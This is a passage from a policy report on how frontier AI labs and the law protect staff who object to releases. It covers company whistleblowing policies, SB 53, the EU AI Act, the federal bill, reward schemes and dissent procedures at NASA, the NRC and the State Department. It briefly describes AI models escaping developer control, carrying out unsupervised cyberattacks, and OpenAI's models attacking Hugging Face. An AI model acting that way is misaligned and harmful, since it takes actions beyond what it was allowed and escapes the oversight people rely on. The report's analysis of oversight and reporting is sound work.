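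OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable up to a point, because no company could reopen every launch that somebody opposed. But executives who overrule an objection will almost always believe they reasoned soundly.

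Compliance decides whether to pass a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no appeal and no direct route to the committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed board members among the people who can receive reports, but the published policy does not. A researcher who fully trusted the policy might therefore feel safe objecting but still expect the objection to achieve nothing.

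People who object to withholding a finding are in an even weaker position. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies cover misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public, Google DeepMind and Meta selected that option, but OpenAI didn't. OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 on a measure that includes the suppression of safety test results, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 10. The definition of a safety concern is so broad that a researcher at OpenAI could argue that hiding a result puts users at risk, but none of OpenAI's examples mentions unpublished findings.

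Staff can also report to an outside authority, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Newspapers and third-party evaluators such as METR are not authorities of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges that European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. When it announced the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It has therefore not accepted the most contentious request in the 2024 letter.

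AIWI still considered the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the 2024 version, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. Most American technology workers have contracts that let employers dismiss them at will, and a policy doesn't normally override a contract.

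### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, though no scandal had forced it to. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, while policies Anthropic hadn't published cover other misconduct.

Anthropic employees can report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out, or to the company's president if they concern the officer. Both are senior managers. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a score of zero on having a separate channel for complaints about executives, such as a line to the board.

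A release can seem unwise without breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy, so when Anthropic loosened its commitments on pausing in February 2026, it also reduced what staff could report as a breach. The channel for reporting breaches may be broader in practice than its title suggests, because the Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for covering poor risk management and pressure to deploy despite worrying levels of risk. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns, including a general forum. A researcher could presumably argue against a release there, but nobody in the forum has a stated duty to reconsider it.

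Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements, and publicly renounced their use in severance deals in July 2024. A co-founder described the terms as ambiguous, but former employees cited in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, say they were explicit and that Anthropic rejected at least one attempt to push back. Its author is hostile to the company and is relaying other people's accounts, so the claim deserves some caution.

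### Companies with unpublished policies

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google's code of conduct lists where staff can take concerns and forbids retaliation. Google promised more in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. It said its investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval, and that it fully protects people who go to outsiders, including accredited journalists, when internal channels fail.

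That would largely meet the 2024 letter's most contentious request. But OpenAI gave the same answer about outsiders, and its published policy protects much less. An employee deciding whether to call a reporter therefore shouldn't rely on her employer's survey answer.

Meta has published a harassment policy and a code of conduct that refers to a whistleblower policy, but outsiders can't obtain the whistleblower policy. By summer 2026 Meta was also drafting a procedure for reporting AI risks, with an option to report anonymously. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a researcher who opposed a launch might well be complaining to the executive who wanted it.

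Meta is also the clearest example of a company that still enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, signed one when she left and later wrote a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta argues that she signed voluntarily, as the Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier edition. Her case does not involve AI models, but a Meta researcher who receives an exit agreement would be sensible to expect the company to enforce it.

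xAI has published no policy. It has stated that employees have protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which wouldn't help someone whose worry is serious but not imminent.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Microsoft, and mentions it only as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and later took the matter to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. According to AIWI, Microsoft kept the product on the market and updated some of its safety features.

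| Company | Public policy | Covers a lawful but unwise release? | Non-disparagement terms | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 13 pages | Yes, but reviewers check how the decision was made | Only mutual ones, by its own account | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Partly, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not clearly | Renounced for severance deals in 2024 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Yes, according to its survey answers | None that restrict safety disclosures, by its own account | 5.6 |
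| Meta | No, only related documents | Yes, according to its survey answers | Enforces at least one | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Unclear | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not graded |

### How much the grades tell us

The scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute, which rated each policy on 29 criteria under five headings, such as reporting channels and investigations, and averaged the results. A separate panel of seven experts then graded each company's governance as a whole. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F.

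The differences among the top three policy scores mean very little. OpenAI scored zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although its policy describes this and AIWI had praised the same feature in the 2024 version. Changing that zero to a 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google's score is based largely on survey answers about a document that outsiders can't read.

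The panel's governance grades are more useful because they also consider how companies have treated people. Meta's policy score isn't far below OpenAI's, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing the agreement with Wynn-Williams. However, much of this evidence consists of allegations. The file on Google includes a sales employee's allegation that the company made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual boasting, and a judge later dismissed all her claims. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

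Graders who read policies can't tell whether employees dare to use them. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing. If that is true, an employee there would reveal something to her manager just by taking the training to learn how to report anonymously.

### Nobody publishes the results

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its whistleblowing policy in full, and Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how the system works, such as how many reports it received, what came of them, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of the people who made reports later left.

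Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have yet to reach Level 1. According to Transformer, one AI company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wouldn't name the company.

No frontier lab has reached Level 2, and none appears to have published how many concerns staff raised, what came of them or whether it found any retaliation. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. Anthropic has come closest. It promised to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and reviews, and it informally gave METR some information about how much staff used its reporting channel, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute credits Microsoft, among other companies, with this kind of openness, including annual whistleblowing statistics, but company-wide totals wouldn't show what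 happened to the few people who objected to an AI model.

Without these figures, employees can't judge whether internal channels are safe. AIWI cites research finding that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share depends partly on how many people report internally, so it doesn't show that internal channels are riskier. Suppose 900 people report internally and 100 go straight to a regulator, and companies punish 10% of each group. Internal reporters would then make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both groups faced the same risk. To calculate the risk, one needs the total number of reports, which the labs don't disclose.

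Even simple figures would help. Suppose a lab disclosed that 40 people had raised safety concerns in one year and that 12 of them had left by the end of the next. If 15% of all staff leave in a typical year, that is twice the six departures one would expect. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to leave. But the board would have good reason to ask about those 12 people, and a researcher weighing an objection would no longer have to guess her chances from the cases that reached the news.

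Labs may worry that such small numbers would identify people, or that critics would treat every report as a scandal. They could deal with the first problem by combining several years of data. The second is harder, because a lab where staff report freely could look worse than one where they are afraid to. Many companies outside AI accept that risk. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

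An anonymous staff survey would avoid both problems, because it measures whether people feel able to report rather than how many do. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No frontier lab appears to have published the share of its staff who agree.

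## What does the law protect?

In nearly every American state, employment is "at will" unless a contract says otherwise. Either side can end it at any time, and the employer doesn't need a good reason. A lab can therefore dismiss a researcher because her manager finds her objections tiresome, unless a law forbids dismissal for that reason. Discrimination laws forbid dismissal for reasons such as race and sex. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing employees for reporting problems, but usually cover only certain kinds of problem reported to certain people.

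### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. She can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. She is protected even if she was wrong about the violation, as long as her belief was reasonable.

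The section doesn't cover warnings about a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged the state's advisers to recommend protecting such warnings too, and pointed out that other laws already do. Federal law, for example, protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous safety condition in good faith, even if no one has broken a rule.

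### SB 53

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The text that the California Legislature passed protects only "covered employees" who report a danger. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model killing or injuring people after its developer loses control of it. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. The text does not protect contractors, although labs often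 hire them to test models.

The danger must also be catastrophic. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, arising from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must cause this harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
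- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Two OpenAI employees asked for closer monitoring some months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but to get this protection the employees would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the attack doesn't appear to have come near either figure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. A researcher in California may hesitate to speak because she can't tell whether the danger she sees could cause 20 deaths or 2,000.

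A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers, or breaches of SB 53, inside the company. It must send the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The quarterly rule is useful because OpenAI's policy gives objectors no direct route to the board's safety committee.

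Under SB 53, an employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it, which is a stricter test. The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify her. If the company identifies and punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53 even if she used the channel properly.

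An employee who wins in court can recover her legal fees as well as damages. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. But California can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's other rules. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised the law for having no proper time limit for claims and no remedies of its own, though the Institute for Law & AI thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies apply.

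### The European Union

A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers, and member states have written it into national law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. On the Act's original timetable, Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. It is unclear how many lab employees have used it.

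The directive protects an employee only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can go straight to the authorities without telling her employer first. She can also go public in limited circumstances, for instance if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities have failed to act in time. The directive counts withheld promotions and negative performance assessments as retaliation, and it also covers relatives who could suffer at work because of her report. SB 53 has no similar protection for relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a serious deterrent in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

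The EU rules are most useful to staff at a lab's offices in Dublin or Paris. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but she would have difficulty contesting a dismissal in California under Irish or French employment law. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which is also outside the EU.

### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report two kinds of problem.

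An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. OpenAI staff complained about such weaknesses for years, and they would not have needed to predict deaths to be protected under the bill. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) defends that wording against the charge that it is too loose. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to show a catastrophe. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

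The bill before the U.S. Senate would let an employee report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague who could act on the problem. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Department of Labor, then take the case to a jury in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

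The bill has been stuck for a year and a half. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the health, education, labour and pensions committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed the original bill as still pending on November 5, and it is unclear whether the amendment will be in the final defence bill.

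If the bill hasn't passed by early January 2027, it will lapse when the new Congress begins. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Half of the bill's original sponsors were Democrats, so someone may well reintroduce it.

Congress could also take some protection away. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that two members of the House released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, possibly including SB 53. It has its own whistleblower protections, but it could still remove state duties that researchers in California can now report developers for breaching.

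### Three objections by one researcher

A hypothetical researcher at a large lab tests models for biological risks. Before a launch, she makes three complaints to her manager and the authorities. The first is that the company failed to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, as SB 53 requires. The second is that the new model could help an amateur make a virus that kills thousands. The third is that her team had nine days to test the model, which was too little time for a sound judgement either way.

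| Law | The unreported incident | The virus | Nine days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Protected | Not protected unless the company broke a law | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected if she has reasonable cause | Protected only if the company broke its published framework or misled the public |
| EU rules, if she works in the EU | Protected if it also breaches the AI Act | Probably protected if the company neglected its duty to reduce the risk | Possibly protected |
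| S. 1792, if passed | Not protected on that ground alone | Protected if the company failed to respond properly | Not protected without a specific danger |

The federal bill would not protect her if she complained only about the unreported incident, because SB 53 is a state law and, among legal breaches, the bill covers only those of federal law. She would also need to report that the company was failing to deal with a substantial danger.

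The same bill might not protect her warning about the virus, for a subtler reason. The bill's definition refers to a failure to respond to a danger, not to the danger itself. On a strict reading, the company hasn't yet failed to respond to anything when she first tells her manager about the virus. Sayidali and colleagues read the bill more generously, as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger.

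The law gives the weakest protection to complaints about rushed testing, though they may be the most common of the three kinds. A researcher with this complaint can't point to a specific danger, because nobody has had time to check for one. The staff who felt rushed over GPT-4o in 2024 had this kind of worry.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and breaking it is now a violation of state law. A safety researcher can report a violation if the company promised a month of testing and allowed nine days, but probably can't if it promised only "appropriate" testing. Bullock and Arnold warned that protecting only reports about breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by also protecting reports of catastrophic dangers, but a company's lawyers still have a reason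 to keep its promises about testing vague.

The AI Act helps her more because it sets a standard that the company didn't write. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. She could argue that nine days of testing fell short of this, though a regulator might disagree.

SB 53 also helps employees who object to withholding a finding. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who knows that a published safety report leaves out an alarming test result can therefore tell the attorney general that the report is misleading. The public may never hear of this disclosure, since it is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of such disclosures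 each year, which could provide the first official figures on how often lab staff report these concerns.

### Telling the wrong person

Whether SB 53 would protect the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October depends on what they had reported and to whom. SB 53 doesn't list METR among the recipients of protected reports, so it wouldn't directly protect Korbak's conversations with METR. It might protect his internal warning that METR would get too little access, but only if he reasonably believed that the warning revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation.

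Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who took a concern to a journalist, even in an emergency. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that this includes members of Congress. The federal bill also covers only "lawful" acts, so an employee who copied confidential files to support her report, as Margaret Mitchell copied files at Google, might lose its protection.

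Reporting a concern to the right person doesn't guarantee action, even when the law fully protects the researcher. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, so the launch could still go ahead.

### Proving why it happened

Sayidali and colleagues cite OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", as an example of how hard retaliation is to prove.

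SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment, even if it wasn't the only reason. The company must then show, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill borrows a similar rule from an aviation safety law. When motives are mixed, this rule puts pressure on the employer to produce records that outsiders usually can't get.

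Retaliation is much harder to prove in a missed promotion than in a dismissal, even where the law covers both. A dismissal has a date, and somebody decided on it. A researcher may miss a promotion because her manager never put her name forward, which leaves no record. If a colleague got the job instead, the company can point to that person's strengths. She also has to show that she would have been promoted if she hadn't objected, when the promotion decision came perhaps eight months later.

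A missed promotion is weaker evidence of retaliation than a dismissal, because many people who never objected to anything also miss promotions. Suppose a fair company dismisses 2% of its researchers in a year, and a company that retaliates dismisses 20% of those who object. An objector's dismissal is then ten times as likely at the second company. Suppose also that the fair company passes over 70% of candidates for promotion. Even if the second company passes over every objector, a missed promotion is only about 1.4 times as likely there. A judge who initially thought there was a 30% chance of retaliation would raise it to 81% after learning of a dismissal, but only to 38% after learning of a missed promotion. With no other evidence, only the dismissed researcher would meet the "more likely than not" standard.

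A researcher who is denied a promotion also has less to gain from suing than one who loses her job. Under the federal bill, a researcher who lost a $400,000 salary and was out of work for a year could claim double her lost pay, or $800,000. A researcher who missed a promotion worth $60,000 a year could claim $120,000 for the same period, and she would have to sue the company she still works for.

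### Paying people to report

None of these laws would pay a researcher for coming forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a government office for AI that would give successful tipsters a share of any penalty. The office would also take anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and advise people who weren't sure they had grounds to report.

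Their model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. According to Beri and Baker, its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. An older law, the False Claims Act, lets private citizens sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Chuck Grassley's office, credits the law with recovering about $85 billion since he strengthened it in 1986, though Grassley has an interest in its success.

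Beri and Baker also studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of at least 17%. The ranges allow for cases where the facts were unclear. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one.

These rates would be a poor guide to a lab researcher's risk, because the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded, and whistleblowers may become famous partly because someone punished them. The financial figure is also weak evidence about rewards, because only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them.

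One objection to rewards is that they attract false tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that useless tips do little harm if the office receiving them rarely acts on them. If false tips often led to fines, companies would have less reason to obey the law, since they could expect to be fined anyway. But sorting tips takes staff, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is far too small. An office handling tips about AI would also need people who could tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one.

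Paying whistleblowers might also lead people who would have reported on principle to see reporting as a transaction. Beri and Baker accept that experiments on this conflict, but think the benefits of paying outweigh the drawbacks. Rewards can also encourage employees to bypass their own company. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's programme pays only for information the government doesn't already have, so an employee who tells her company first risks losing the reward. Payments also depend on politics. The SEC awarded only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years.

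The reward would have to be large to persuade a lab researcher to report. The lone objector in the earlier example would need more than $3 million if money were her only reason. For a 30% share to reach that amount, the company would have to pay a penalty of over $10 million, but SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Beri and Baker recognise this problem and recommend raising penalties and giving the tipster a larger share than the SEC does.

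Even a generous programme would pay only for reports that led to a penalty. The researcher could earn a reward for reporting the hidden incident, but not for warning about the virus or the nine days of testing if the company had broken no law. If she persuaded her managers to follow the law before the launch, she would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

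## Which organisational designs lower the cost of objecting?

A lawsuit over retaliation is slow and begins after the objector has been harmed. An organisation can also change its procedures so that objectors have less to fear or a better chance of success. NASA, the US nuclear regulator and the State Department have tried this for decades, and economists and psychologists have tested related ideas in experiments.

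### NASA's second chain of command

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

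Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation. After he and the engineer Roger Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened, both lost responsibilities at work, even though events had publicly proved them right. McDonald recovered his position and led the redesign of the faulty joint only after members of Congress pressured Thiokol.

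In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided against it. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads, and the draft is a rare written record of an objection someone chose to withhold. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

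The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA now has two chains of command. Project managers are responsible for cost and schedule, while specialists called technical authorities are responsible for engineering, safety and crew health. The specialists report to officials such as the agency's chief engineer, so they can oppose a launch without opposing the person who controls their budget.

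NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent, open to people outside the technical authorities. The dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint paper with the facts they agree on and each side's argument and recommendation. They take it to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The project may go ahead in the meantime, but its manager has to tell his superiors that he is proceeding at risk. The procedure would have given Rocha an accepted way to appeal above his superiors, so doing it would have looked less disloyal.

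In the best-known test, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely that July. O'Connor kept his job for years afterwards. Scolese had apparently been wrong about the outcome, but he still became NASA's third-ranking official in 2007 and its acting head in 2009.

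That is encouraging, but Scolese and O'Connor were two of the most senior people at the agency, and giving a verdict was their job. They also accepted Griffin's decision without appealing, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the foam had damaged their shuttle. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the agency would treat a junior engineer who kept objecting.

### A right to a written answer

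The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, gives its staff two formal ways to object. An employee whose job is to approve a document can refuse and file a non-concurrence, which sets out her reasons. The official responsible for the document must reply in writing before it becomes final, and both statements stay on the record. To challenge an established position, she can file a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews her case, with one member chosen from names she suggests. A senior manager then decides, and she can appeal.

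None of the published release procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives an objector a right to a written answer before a launch.

Requiring a written answer to an objection mostly raises the chance that the objection works. An official who has to explain a decision may find that he can't justify it, and if he ignores a good argument, his answer is evidence that he did. In the earlier example of the lone objector who risks $1.5 million, doubling her chance of success from 5% to 10% cuts the value she must place on changing the decision, for objecting to be worthwhile, from $3 million to $1.5 million. Halving her risk of punishment would have the same effect but is probably harder for a company to arrange.

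The NRC's procedures seem to have done less to protect people's careers. In the agency's surveys, some employees who used the procedures reported lower appraisals, missed promotions or exclusion from work. The agency forbids all of these penalties, but they are the hardest to prove. The surveys record what people believed, and someone who lost an argument may blame it for a later disappointment. To check these beliefs, the NRC would have to compare the employees' promotions with those of similar colleagues who never used the procedures.

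Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. The NRC reviewed and rejected his argument, then rejected his appeal. By then he was teaching at the agency's training centre in Tennessee. He kept a job and got reasoned answers, but the public record doesn't establish whether his objections contributed to his move.

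The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send policy objections to the secretary of state's planning staff, who must give a substantive reply, normally within 60 working days. The department's rules forbid reprisals. Unlike most corporate reporting systems, the channel is meant for people who think a lawful policy is mistaken, so it closely fits the case of a researcher who thinks a lawful release is unwise.

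Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent one of the earliest dissents that April. In the telegram, he and his colleagues protested against their government's silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had him removed from his post, and he never became an ambassador, but the diplomats' professional association gave him an award for the telegram. His case fits the pattern in the workplace studies, where objectors gain respect from their peers but lose it with their bosses.

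In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. His press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The State Department's rule against reprisals hadn't changed, but the remark came from someone closer to the president, which gave diplomats a reason to doubt that the rule would protect them if they signed another dissent.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and asked for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. Kabul fell a month later. The diplomats had reached the right person quickly and without any known penalty, but it is hard to say how much their warning changed.

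### Hiding the real complaints

A formal dissent identifies the person objecting, but economists have worked on a way to collect complaints so that nobody, including the people running the survey, can be sure who really complained.

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether it should delay a release. Before anyone sees the answers, software changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every real "yes" unchanged. The company sees 28 "yes" answers.

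If nobody had wanted a delay, it would have expected about 20. If t is the true share of employees who want one, the share of "yes" answers should be t + 0.2 × (1 − t). Setting this equal to 0.28 gives

t = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10

About 10 of the 28 "yes" answers came from employees who want a delay, and the software produced the other 18. If a manager looks up one employee and finds a "yes", there is only a 36% chance (10 in 28) that the employee gave that answer herself, so she can deny it and nobody can prove otherwise.

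Survey researchers have used a related method since the 1960s, in which the respondent privately flips a coin or spins a dial to decide whether to answer truthfully. This method depends on people following instructions, and a nervous employee may say "no" however the coin lands. Letting the software do the randomising is safer, provided employees believe that it works as described. If staff suspect their company of searching their messages for leaks, an outside organisation would probably have to run the survey.

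Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed the theory in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). They saw that hiding the answers isn't enough, because a manager can also learn from how the board reacts. If the board investigates a launch only when somebody complains, an investigation proves that somebody did. The board therefore also has to make its reaction less revealing.

For example, a board might examine 60% of the launches that draw a complaint and 20% of those that don't. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that his researcher had complained should raise this to only 25% if the board examines his launch. But the board would ignore four complaints in ten, which is hard to accept if one of them might be about a dangerous model. It could instead examine every launch that draws a complaint and half of the rest. The manager's estimate would then rise to only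 18%, and the board would ignore no complaints, but it would have to carry out many more examinations.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested the survey method in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023) by telephoning more than 2,000 workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer and asking whether their supervisors had harassed them. The researchers recorded some workers' answers as given. For others, they recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", told the workers so, and corrected for it afterwards.

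| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with random "yes" answers | Approximate rate with random "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 6% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 7% |

The researchers also tried having interviewers build rapport with workers and leaving out questions that identified a worker's team. Neither significantly increased reports, which suggests that companies may need more than a warm tone and a promise of anonymity.

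Because the researchers assigned the survey methods at random, this is much better evidence than anyone has for NASA's or the State Department's procedures. But the study measured how many people reported, not what happened to them later, and nobody could check whether the reports were true. Safety researchers also differ from garment workers who report being hit, because they are often reporting a judgement rather than something they know happened to them.

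One weakness of the method at a lab is that the number of real complaints is uncertain, especially in small groups. Even if none of 100 employees had concerns, the company would get 28 or more "yes" answers about 3% of the time. In a team of ten with one worried person, it should expect about three "yes" answers, but it would get at least three about a third of the time if nobody was worried. The method would work for a whole research division, but hardly at all for the few people who have seen a particular test result.

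The survey also protects known critics least. If a manager already thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher opposes the release, a "yes" beside her name raises it to 83%. The company learns that about ten people want a delay, but not why. That could give a board reason to ask more questions, but somebody would still have to explain the problem.

### Assigning someone to disagree

A company could make objecting somebody's job. A devil's advocate argues against a plan whatever she privately thinks, so her boss has no reason to see her objections as disloyal. The role would reduce the risk of punishment almost to zero.

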